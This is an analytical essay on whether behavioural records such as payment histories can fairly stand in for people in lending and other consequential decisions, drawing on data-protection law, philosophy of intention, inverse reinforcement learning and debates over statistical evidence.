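# Can a Behavioural Record Stand In for a Person in Decisions That Affect Them?

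## What a behavioural record is and what it is asked to show

A behavioural record is the data an institution has captured and stored about what a person has done. Banks record payments, police forces record arrests, employers record clock-in times and shops record purchases. Institutions collect much of this data to run their own affairs, but they also use it to make consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially affect someone's money, work, liberty, health or access to services. A lender consults payment history when deciding whether to grant a loan, and a judge consults arrests when deciding whether to release a defendant.

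The practice is older than machine learning. *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the US Privacy Protection Study Commission's report to President Carter, described records as standing between individuals and organisations, and found that they affected people more easily, more broadly and often more unfairly than in the past. Organisations still had good reason to rely on them. A lender with a million customers cannot know them personally, and a record costs little to consult and is the same for everyone who consults it. But many decisions depend on things nobody wrote down, above all what the person intended and the circumstances in which they acted or now live, such as illness, job loss or a lack of alternatives.

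### From an event to a score

Suppose a loan instalment is due on 1 March and no money arrives. The lender's system compares the ledger with the repayment schedule and logs an entry with an account number, a date, an amount and a code for "unpaid". The entry has no field for the reason. If the borrower telephoned to explain, there may be a note of the call in a different system.

At the end of the year a program counts the entries and produces a variable, "payments missed in the last twelve months", with a value of 3. The dates and amounts have now dropped out as well. The variable then enters a rule. Suppose that every borrower starts with 700 points, loses 40 for each missed payment and needs 600 for a new loan. A borrower with three missed payments has 700 − (3 × 40) = 580 points, and the lender refuses. (The figures are invented, and a real scorecard would use many more variables.)

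Each of these steps removes information from the record, but the last one also adds some. The count of 3 is a fact about payments, whereas the 580 is a claim about a person based on how other borrowers behaved. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) divides this process into two parts. An organisation first generates a profile by searching data for patterns and inferring characteristics from them, then applies it by treating someone in the light of those characteristics. According to *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, a profile assembled from searches, buying habits or phone data is itself new personal data about the individual. A Council of Europe text on profiling adds that this may be data that the person never supplied and could not reasonably assume the organisation has, and that automatic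 use of pre-set rules of inference can make it inaccurate.

Organisations can also pass behavioural records to one another. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) distinguishes five phases in online advertising: firms collect data, store it, analyse it, disclose it to others and use it to target advertisements. In its simplified example, a firm profiles someone who often visits websites about cars and soccer as a male sports enthusiast, and after booking a flight to Amsterdam that person may see advertisements for tickets to an Ajax match. A mistake there does little harm. The disclosure phase matters more in lending or hiring, because the institution that decides may have had no part in making the record. Assessments of credit, insurance and welfare claims had until 2000 rested mainly on data that organisations collected from the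 person for that purpose, but Bygrave expected that year that they would come to rely on data already in other organisations' databases. Applicants can explain something on an application form, but they have no such opportunity when the institution buys a file from a third party.

### Three borrowers

This report uses three invented borrowers, Ana, Ben and Carl, as its example throughout. Each has the same kind of loan from the same lender, and each missed three payments in one year. Ana had lost her job and has since found a new one. Ben was in hospital but had enough money in his account to cover every payment. Carl could have paid but chose not to.

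Ana, Ben and Carl all have 580 points on the scorecard above, and no other scorecard could separate them if their records are the same. Let *h* be everything relevant that happened to a borrower, *r*(*h*) the part of it that the lender recorded, and *f* the rule that turns the record into a decision. If *r*(*h*) is the same for all three, then *f*(*r*(*h*)) is also the same, whatever *f* is. Replacing the scorecard with a more sophisticated model changes only *f*, so the lender still can't tell them apart. To do that, the lender has to change *r* by recording more or by asking the borrowers.

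Recording more helps some people and not others. Suppose the lender also obtains each borrower's bank statements. Ana's show her wages stopping in one month and starting again in another, which makes her case fairly clear. Ben and Carl now look alike, because both had the money and neither paid. This hurts Ben, who looked merely unreliable before and now looks unwilling to pay. His stay in hospital is still information outside the record, meaning a relevant fact that the record does not contain but that inquiry or conversation, perhaps a single telephone call, could reveal.

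### Four things a decision may be about

Whether the lender needs to make that call depends on what it is trying to decide. A decision about a person may concern what they did, what they will do, what they need or what they deserve, and a record that helps with one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

Payment records are most reliable about what someone did. A clerk can check the ledger to see whether Ben's March instalment arrived, and the answer will be right unless somebody posted the money to the wrong account. But a missing payment shows only that Ben did not pay, not that he refused to, though a debt collector might write either.

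A decision about a new loan depends mostly on what the borrower will do, which the lender predicts from how other people with similar records behaved. Suppose that 30 of every 100 borrowers with three missed payments miss more the following year. The lender can set its interest rates by that figure and be right about the group as a whole. But if the group consists of equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Carl, with risks of 10, 10 and 70 per cent, the 30 per cent average is wrong for every one of them. A lender that cares only about its total losses may not mind. Ana has more reason to, because she pays a higher rate to cover the risk of borrowers like Carl.

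If the lender runs a hardship scheme, or if a welfare office consults the same file, the decision is about need. The missed payment is then a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of need itself. Ana needed smaller instalments during her months without work, Ben needed somebody to authorise a transfer, and Carl needed nothing. The proxy can also miss need entirely, which is perhaps a more serious failure. A borrower who skips meals to keep up the instalments has a spotless record and may need help more than any of the three.

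The fourth question is what the person deserves. A lender that adds a penalty or marks a customer as dishonest implies that the customer is to blame, and blame depends on whether they could have acted otherwise and why they acted as they did. Most people would excuse Ben, at least partly excuse Ana, and hold Carl responsible, but the ledger contains none of the facts behind those reactions. The lender recorded payments correctly but did not set out to record ability or choice, so its record can be adequate for the first question and fail the fourth. A longer history might offer hints. If Carl's arrears always coincided with a full bank account, it would be reasonable to suspect that he chose not to pay, but the statements from Ben's months in hospital would support the same suspicion about him.

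In practice the four overlap. A lender may refuse Ana a loan based only on a forecast of whether she will repay, and she may take the refusal as a reproach. If an employer later uses the same score to judge whether she is trustworthy, the question has shifted from prediction towards what she deserves, though the data is unchanged.

### Evidential and moral adequacy

A record can be adequate for a decision in two senses. It is evidentially adequate if it supports the judgement reliably enough for what is at stake. Three missed payments are ample grounds for sending a reminder letter, but poor grounds for concluding that a customer is a fraud. A record is morally adequate if deciding from it alone gives the person what they are due, which it may fail to do even when the judgement is accurate.

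Suppose the lender's model correctly identifies Carl as someone who could pay but would not, and the lender penalises him without contacting him. Carl may still complain that nobody asked him. One could reply that an accurate judgement is all a borrower can reasonably demand of a lender, particularly if the borrower has no excuse to offer. Or one could hold that Carl was due a hearing, meaning a chance to give his own account, before or after the decision, to someone able to change it. Better prediction will not settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree on how accurate the model is.

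Whether the record is enough is also a separate question from whether a human must decide. The lender could fix the record without involving an employee by letting Ana upload her new employment contract through an online form and having a program raise her score. The lender could instead have a clerk read "580" from a screen and press "refuse", but the decision would still rest on the same incomplete record. People who object to automated decisions often object both to the inadequate record and to the absence of a human, and early law on the subject did not separate the two complaints either.

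### How the worry entered law

Bygrave traces the legal rule to France. Its source is the act of January 1978 on computing, files and liberties. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, adopted the final text on 21 December 1977. Article 2 of that text, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (Sénat, 1977), bars courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative bodies and private parties may use such processing, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. The text contains no reason for the stricter treatment of courts. A plausible reason is that courts often decide what people deserve, and a profile is least useful for that.

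Article 3 of the French act also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when an institution invoked the results against them. Article 36 let them demand the correction of data that was inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. Ana's three entries were accurate, so she would have had to argue under Article 36 that they were incomplete or ambiguous, which would be a fair criticism.

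Few countries copied these provisions until the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990. Its draft kept close to the French wording. According to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a later legal analysis, the draft let people refuse any decision by an administrative body or private party that judged their conduct only from an automated profile. The Commission said it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. In a passage Bygrave quotes, it warned that extensive profiles held by powerful institutions deprive "the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes within those institutions" when the decisions rest solely on his "data shadow".

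This first reason concerns the person's loss of influence, and it applies even when the data shadow is accurate. Suppose Ben's lender had guessed from his pharmacy purchases that he was ill and waived the arrears. The result would have been right, but on the Commission's reasoning Ben would still have lost something, because he had no part in reaching it. Bygrave himself also doubts the accuracy of these data images. He calls them attenuated and often misleading, and there have since been examples in deployed systems. He sees a threat to human dignity when the images take precedence over the person.

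The Commission's second reason concerned the people who use the machine. It appeared in the explanation of the amended proposal, which CIPIL, a Cambridge law centre that keeps the drafting papers, dates to October 1992. The Commission wrote that the output of sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This was a fear about the future rather than a finding. It also fits poorly with the rule it was meant to support, which covered only decisions based solely on automatic processing. If officials defer to scores, a clerk who reads "580" from the screen is as much of a problem as a program that refuses on its own. The Commission insisted that "human judgement must have its place", and gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on a computerised psychological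 test, but it left largely open what that judgement should consist of.

Bygrave reads "solely" loosely to avoid the awkwardness. In his view, a decision counts as solely automated if no person actively assesses the result before it becomes final, even if it goes out under somebody's name. The clerk's refusal would then fall under the rule.

Article 15 of the directive that Europe adopted in 1995 required member states to give people the right to refuse to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them, and that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as "performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct". Article 15 applied according to the effect on the person, whereas the French rule of 1978 had applied to one type of judgement, the assessment of conduct.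 The directive's list included both past conduct and creditworthiness, which is a forecast. The list was open-ended but did not mention need.

The exceptions were wide. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, explains that an institution could decide automatically when making a contract if it granted the person's request, or if it provided safeguards "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". A lender could approve Ana by machine, but if it refused her, it had to give her a safeguard of that kind. This is less than a hearing, because the wording does not require that anyone who receives her point of view be able to change the result. On Bygrave's reading, if a person's objection succeeded, the institution had to review its criteria critically, but it did not have to change them or consider anything further.

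He also noticed a gap affecting people whose requests are approved. In his example, a bank's automated service offers an applicant a loan on terms that seem favourable, but the program leaves out details of the applicant's life that would have qualified them for a larger loan on better terms. The applicant has no reason to complain and, since the bank granted the request, possibly no right to. European law still includes a right of this type, and the European Commission's *Can I be subject to automated individual decision-making, including profiling* illustrates it with the refusal of an online credit application, the outcome that Ana, Ben and Carl all received.

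## Arguments about whether conduct reveals intention

A lender that marks a customer as dishonest makes a claim about the customer's intentions. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked whether conduct alone can support such a claim.

### Character as a pattern of conduct

The best case for relying on the record comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that a motive is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain situations. When a stone breaks a window, the blow is the cause, but the brittleness of the glass, which is roughly its disposition to shatter when struck hard, also helps explain the breakage. Ryle thought that motives explain actions in the same way. A man who boasts from vanity does so because he does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he finds the chance, and he need not feel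 a private pang of vanity first.

Ryle argued that people discover one another's motives by induction from behaviour. If a motive were a private feeling, he reasoned, nobody could test a claim about someone else's, and making such claims would be "like water-divining in places where well-sinking was forbidden". Yet people make these judgements all the time and can correct their mistakes. His example was a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, either from patriotism or to escape military service. If asked, the man would probably not be frank, even with himself. Ryle advised checking whether the man's conduct on other occasions fits someone timid who dislikes regimentation, or someone who cares little for money and would give up anything to help win the war.

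On this view, a motive is a pattern of conduct, so a long payment history is the right kind of evidence about Carl, the borrower who had the money and chose not to pay. With enough years of data, a lender would be observing Carl's real motive rather than a substitute for it.

But Ryle's evidence was much broader than a ledger, and included what people say, what embarrasses them and what they daydream about. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, adds that Ryle did not set out to define a trait such as vanity in terms of inputs and outputs. A payment record contains little beyond an input, the instalment falling due, and an output, whether the money arrives.

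A person's character is also different from their motive for a particular act. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, discusses an objection, originating with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that a person can act from vanity just once without being vain. People also act out of character. Alvarez accepts that character is a good clue to motive, but it does not settle what the motive was on one occasion. Suppose Carl had paid on time for ten years and then withheld three instalments out of anger at a new fee. His long record would show that he is punctual, but it would be misleading about the three months in dispute.

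### One act under several descriptions

Anscombe's own work gives a different reason for doubt. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing a house's supply and poisoning the people who live there, and all these descriptions are true at once. A man who knew nothing about the poison would move his arm in the same way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. An action is therefore intentional only "under a description". Responsibility depends on the description too. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, someone may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, so before blaming him we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, whose it was.

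An institution chooses one description of an act in advance and applies it to everybody. Suppose a borrower closes an old bank account to save the monthly charge, forgetting that her loan instalments come out of it. She meant to close the account, but by the same act she unintentionally stopped her payments. The lender's system has a code for missed payments and will log "unpaid". The entry is true, but she would not recognise it as an account of what she was doing.

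Anscombe argued against treating intentions as purely inner, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, and people can usually tell without trouble what someone is intentionally doing. An observer at the pump could look for the poison or ask the man why he was pumping. Her argument therefore counts against sparse records more than against observation itself, and Ryle could have accepted most of it.

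### Wants, beliefs and options

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a want and a belief together explain an action. Even Ryle's boaster, he pointed out, must have wanted admiration and believed that boasting would produce it. An observer who sees only the boast has to infer both at once, and a mistake about one produces a mistake about the other. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew this will naturally conclude that the walker wanted a walk. In fact, the walker wanted a drink and did not know the opening hours.

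The same action can be consistent with opposite desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player with a very strong hand who matches her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that her cards are better. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and believe, from his confident play, that his cards are better.

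What people choose also depends on what else they could have chosen. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Someone who saw only that she took nothing might conclude that she dislikes apples. Sen also compared a person who fasts with a person who starves. They eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about statistical models. Choices show what people value only relative to the options and information they had, and if a model omits a constraint, the effect of that constraint can be included in its estimate of what people value.

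Steinhardt and Evans give a general warning that if a model wrongly treats someone as able to do something, it may infer that they place a high value on not doing it. This error makes Ben, who is in hospital with money in his account, look unwilling to pay.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a very long record would not clear up such confusions without assumptions that no record can supply. Their argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods meant to infer what someone wants from what they do.

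One model of a person has two parts. The reward, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, *p*, represents how the person turns wants into acts, including any biases and failures of reasoning. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer can learn π by watching the person but can never see *p* or *R*, and so has to find a pair that would produce the behaviour.

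Many pairs would explain the same conduct. In one situation from Carl's year, an instalment is due, the money is in his account and he does not pay. Each row of this table gives a pair that would explain why.

| Planner | Reward for paying | Reward for withholding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Carl withholds |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Carl withholds |
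| Fixed habit: withholds whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Carl withholds |

A rational Carl wants to keep the money, while an anti-rational Carl would prefer to pay but does the opposite of what he wants. A Carl with a fixed habit has no preference. Ryle had noted that any single action might conceivably come from habit rather than a motive, though he thought this explanation was nearly always false.

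The same trick works for any behaviour. The rational explanation awards one point for whatever the person does and nothing for anything else. The anti-rational one reverses both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so it treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Applying it to the reversed reward gives −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two reversals cancel out. The habit explanation uses a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of wants.

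More data does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen. This makes the problem worse than a more familiar one in the same field. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if everyone chose optimally, apart from some random variation, many different rewards would produce the same behaviour. Watching optimal choices in a wide enough range of environments can resolve much of that ambiguity, but no range of environments would distinguish Carl from his anti-rational double, who would behave the same way in all of them.

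Choosing the simplest explanation of Carl's behaviour would favour explanations that nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any pair that explains Carl has to contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table are hardly more complicated than that. The habit, for example, consists of the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards. A realistic account of Carl would need to be longer, because it would have to describe his biases and how strong each of them is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include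 details of that sort.

This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. The authors argue that realistic accounts are more complex, but they call this a conjecture and do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account of Carl is very short. But the problem of reversal does not depend on the conjecture. In any ordinary language, reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. If the true account of Carl is that he wants to keep the money and acts accordingly, an account on which he wants the opposite is about as simple.

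### The assumptions that choose between explanations

To get any further, the observer has to assume something about how people turn wants into acts. A common choice is noisy rationality, which means that people usually take the better option, and do so more reliably the bigger the difference. Let *d* be how much more Carl values paying than withholding, and let σ be the amount of noise in his choices. In the standard model the probability that he pays is

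P(pay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/σ)).

Suppose that Carl paid nine of twelve instalments. That suggests a probability of 0.75, which makes *d*/σ about 1.1. The record fixes only this ratio, so Carl may care a great deal about paying and be very erratic, or care slightly and be fairly consistent. The probability is also 0.75 if *d* and σ are both negative, as they are for the anti-rational Carl, and only the assumption that σ is positive rules out this case.

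Under that assumption, the model gives a positive *d*, which means that Carl prefers to pay and his three missed payments are noise. This is wrong, because he chose not to pay. Economists read the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in economic models of this kind people always choose what is best for them, given facts that they can see and the observer cannot, so the variation looks random only from outside. On that reading, Carl had a reason in each of the three months. The equation and the data are the same whether the missed payments are read as slips or as deliberate choices.

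Steinhardt and Evans show that a single assumption can change what a model infers about a person's intentions. In their simulation, a person has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, because a rational person would do it on the first day or never. The other model allows that she may give too much weight to immediate costs, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Carl's payment record would not distinguish him from a borrower who meant to pay every month and kept putting it off.

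Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They cannot come from observation alone. Almost everyone would rightly dismiss the anti-rational Carl as absurd, but the ledger would not be their basis for doing so.

### The inversion problem

Carl's anti-rational double is invented, but people often do things they would rather not do. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry registers that the bags empty quickly and keeps replacing them with large ones, so the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry successfully predicts what its owner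 will eat, but it does not learn their preferences, which its makers had promised it would do.

"The Inversion Problem" describes cases where the goal concerns a mental state but the data contains only behaviour, so someone has to infer the first from the second. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times at which sound waves return, and uses physics to convert them into distances, since the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behavioural data requires psychology in the same way, but people seldom notice because the meaning of a click or a purchase seems obvious. More data of the same kind improves predictions of behaviour but doesn't help anyone infer the mental state.

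Those who doubt that conduct reveals intention have their best evidence in an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). The news feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or of a different religion in India. When users were asked how much they would like to see particular posts, their answers showed no such preference. The researchers argue that the algorithm had learned from users' quick, unreflective clicks. This explanation relies on what users said, and people may be reluctant to admit to a bias, but two other findings make it more credible. The tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

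The problem also arises with experts' behaviour. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns what they wrote, including when they were tired, and some studies suggest that errors are up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift. A lender that trained a program on its clerks' past decisions about who was "unwilling to pay" would face this problem twice, because it would have to infer the clerks' considered judgement from their entries and then the borrowers' intentions from that judgement.

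### Do people do any better?

A defender of automated decisions could reply that all of this applies to people too, since a bank clerk cannot see Carl's wants either. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that their result covers human observers as much as machines. Yet people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

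This reply seems right to me in substance, but it raises a difficulty for both sides of the debate. The result shows that any verdict about intention rests partly on assumptions about how people normally behave. It does not show that intentions are unknowable; if it did, courts would have to stop distinguishing murder from accident. The assumptions are safest for ordinary people in ordinary conditions and least safe when someone is ill, addicted, under pressure or confused, which is often when a missed payment has an excuse.

 

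The shared assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so Carl's reputation might depend on which clerk opened his file. A programmer could also write "people in hospital often cannot pay" into a model, which would apply it to Ben more consistently than a busy clerk would. The argument from hidden intentions therefore shows that somebody has to supply assumptions, but not that a person has to decide each case.

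### Would a richer record help?

More data can help a good deal once some assumptions are in place. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences, including how they trade off time against distance, hills and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on the project's measure of quality. Route choice is a favourable case because the map shows most of the alternatives a traveller had, whereas a lender has no comparable record of what a borrower could have done.

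Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting data on several kinds of behaviour that differ in how deliberate they are. Reading an article to the end is better evidence of a person's considered preferences than clicking on it. In lending, a missed payment could be an oversight, but cancelling a standing order takes several steps, so a borrower who did that in each of the three months probably meant to. Kleinberg and colleagues warn, however, that a less automatic measure is still not unbiased.

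They also propose surveying a small number of people and applying the findings to everyone else. A lender could ask a few hundred borrowers why they missed payments and learn which patterns usually go with illness. This would improve its guesses on average, but the lender would assume Ben missed payments for the reason typical of borrowers with similar records, and his reason might be different.

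The length of a record also complicates inference, because people change as they learn. Most methods for inferring what a person wants assume that the person already chooses fairly well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that some methods work under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other settings no guarantee is possible. A first-time borrower's early arrears may similarly reflect inexperience with due dates more than any attitude to debt.

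### The person's own account

The lender could also ask Carl what he intends. A defender of the record will answer that what Carl says is only more behaviour, and that he has a good reason to lie. Ryle went further and denied that people have special access to their own motives. He held that they discover their own motives in much the same way as other people's, with more memories to draw on but also more bias, and that an impartial and discerning spectator is generally the better judge. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

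These doubts apply most strongly to questions about character, such as whether Carl is an honest person. Ryle was much less sceptical about people's knowledge of what they were doing at a particular time. Someone who was paying attention can usually say what they were doing without any research, though not necessarily whether they succeeded. A borrower may know that she tried to make a transfer but be wrong about whether it went through. The ledger records whether it went through but not what she was trying to do, so asking her gives the lender information that a more accurate ledger would not.

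An account can also be useful without being trustworthy. If Ben says that he was in hospital from February to May, the lender can ask for a discharge letter, which it had no reason to look for before he spoke. If Carl tells the same story, he will have to produce a letter too. Circumstances are easier to check than motives, and a true account of someone's reasons may still leave the motive unclear. Alvarez describes someone who gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic illness. The motive may be compassion, or it may be greed, if the person wanted to stop the cost of care from using up an inheritance.

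### When only a forecast is needed

The case against the record is much weaker if the lender only wants to know whether Carl will pay. The rational, anti-rational and habitual Carls behave identically, so a lender that could predict one could predict them all. Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point with someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will be wrong about their motive, but for many purposes that would not matter.

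Intention matters when conditions change. Lenders know only what a borrower did under the terms that applied, not what the borrower would do under other terms. If a lender started collecting instalments automatically on payday, a procrastinator's arrears would probably disappear, whereas someone determined not to pay would cancel the arrangement. Their past records could be identical, in which case a forecast based on those records would be wrong about at least one of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that an artificial agent's behaviour only partly reveals its picture of how the world works, which limits what anyone can predict about its actions in new conditions.

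Economists meet this problem when they assess new policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied so little, researchers could not predict from past behaviour alone what would happen if the government cut it. They instead estimated what car owners wanted, using a model of how people buy and trade cars, and simulated how owners would respond to different tax rates. Where a policy has varied enough in the past, researchers may be able to predict its effects from a summary of behaviour, without working out what people want.

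For routine lending on familiar terms, the lack of information about a borrower's intentions is therefore a weak objection to relying on the record, though the lack of information about circumstances may be a stronger one. Ana's new job, for example, makes her more likely to pay, whatever her motives were last year. The lender can also test its forecasts by waiting a year and counting the payments. It cannot test the entry "dishonest" on Carl's file this way, because a procrastinator could have missed the same three payments and might miss the next one too.

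## Arguments about judging one person by what others did

The lender expects Ben to miss more payments because other borrowers with three missed payments did. If most of them had paid on time afterwards, his three missed payments would be no cause for concern. So even a forecast that uses only Ben's own record depends on other people's records.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, uses the term "actuarial inference" for judging one person by what others did. An institution looks at what proportion of people with some feature turned out a certain way, and is roughly as confident that another person with that feature will too. Her early example is a 1933 parole tool from Chicago. It sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status, work history and previous arrests, and parole boards saw how often the police had rearrested past members of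 a prisoner's group. Later tools use far more variables, but Jorgensen argues that their scores still reflect what happened to similar people and offer no deep insight into anyone's true nature.

A lender could try to avoid relying on other people's records by counting only Ben's own payments. If he paid 57 of his last 60 instalments, the lender might put the chance of his paying the next one at 95 per cent. This assumes that Ben will go on much as before, which is itself a generalisation about how people behave. The method would also give anything that has not yet happened to him a probability of zero, so it could never predict a first default.

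The chance that a warning about someone is right also depends on how common the predicted outcome is among other people. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, describes a test that flags 90 per cent of the people who have some property and wrongly flags 20 per cent of those who do not. Suppose a lender uses such a test to predict default among 1,000 borrowers. If 100 of them will default, the test flags 90 of those and 180 others, so a flagged borrower has a 33 per cent chance of defaulting. If 300 will default, it flags 270 of those and 140 others, so the chance is 66 per cent, though the borrower's own file could be the same in both cases.

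### The prison yard and the blue bus

Since at least the 1970s, legal philosophers have argued about judging one person by what others did, usually using invented cases. In one, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and there is no evidence of which prisoner took no part. Jones was one of the 100, so the probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent. Most scholars think that a court should not convict him on that basis. Yet they would accept the word of an eyewitness who identified him, even if such witnesses are right only 95 per cent of the time.

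The blue bus case has a lower standard of proof. A bus hits a woman who cannot identify it, and she sues the Blue Bus Company because it runs 90 per cent of the buses in the area. A civil court needs only to find the claim more likely than not, and 90 per cent is well above half. Many people still feel that she has not proved her claim. Psychologists have found the same reaction in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

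Chiao calls such evidence "bare" because it shows how often something occurs in a group but doesn't distinguish one member from another. The lender's evidence about Ben is bare because it applies equally to Carl.

### Evidence with the right cause

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) gives an influential explanation of the difference. In its example, Mrs Smith is injured when she swerves to avoid a weaving taxi and hits a parked car. She could not see which firm the taxi belonged to, and the town has only two, Red Cab and Green Cab. Suppose that Red Cab had most of the taxis on the road that night. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the worry, a verdict against Red Cab would probably be right, but only by luck. Thomson wanted evidence that in some way guarantees that a correct verdict is not just luck. The notes point out that this guarantee cannot simply be a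 higher probability, because individualised evidence often raises the probability of a claim only a little, while statistics can raise it a great deal.

She answered that individualised evidence has a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness reports a red cab, the colour of the cab probably caused the report. If a robber's DNA is on the knife, it is there because he held it. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection, because it would have been the same whichever firm's driver was weaving across the road.

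By this test, the lender's ledger holds individualised evidence that Ben did not pay in March, because his not paying caused the entry. A default next year cannot have caused any entry yet, so the ledger cannot hold the same sort of evidence for it. At best, the entry and a later default may share a cause, such as a lasting illness. Most forecasts from a behavioural record will therefore count as statistical, however much personal data they use.

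Chiao repeats an objection that several philosophers have made to the causal account. If Jones had stayed out of the attack, the evidence would have shown 98 guilty prisoners rather than 99, so his conduct did affect the statistic. A defender of Thomson could reply that the connection has to be closer, since every other attacker affected the count in the same way. But then causation alone no longer separates the two sorts of evidence, because the evidence must also distinguish Jones from the people around him.

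### From verdicts to loans

Holm's *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (2023) extends the debate from courtrooms to lending, medical referrals and child protection. He considers decisions in which some property makes a person merit a benefit. In his simplest example, a lender approves everyone with a full-time job and has a file that lists who has one. The computer breaks down before the lender pays out, so the lender uses an algorithm that predicts who is employed from education and demographic data, with perhaps 95 per cent accuracy. The evidence is now statistical, but applicants must still have a job to merit the loan, and probably having one is not enough.

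Holm concludes that the lender must be justified in believing that an applicant has a job before it treats them as having one. He draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak's analysis of blame. In her example, a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. The owner may be fairly confident that Jake took it, but she cannot yet blame him. She also cannot blame him in proportion to the odds, because the right amount of blame depends on how serious the theft was, and she must first settle whether he did it. If merit works the same way, and bare statistics cannot justify a belief about one person, then an institution that has only statistics should not award or refuse a benefit.

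The claim that bare statistics cannot justify a belief needs defending, because a probability of 99 per cent seems high enough. The usual defence uses lotteries. The holder of one ticket in a million can be almost certain that it will lose, but many people would deny that she knows this until she sees the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint numbers as rarely as tickets win. One explanation is that the newspaper's report is sensitive to the result. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed her number, whereas the odds would have been the same. The philosopher Martin Smith proposes instead that good evidence makes error surprising. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a grudge. If the court convicts the one innocent prisoner on statistics alone, the error needs no such explanation, because one prisoner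 had to be the exception.

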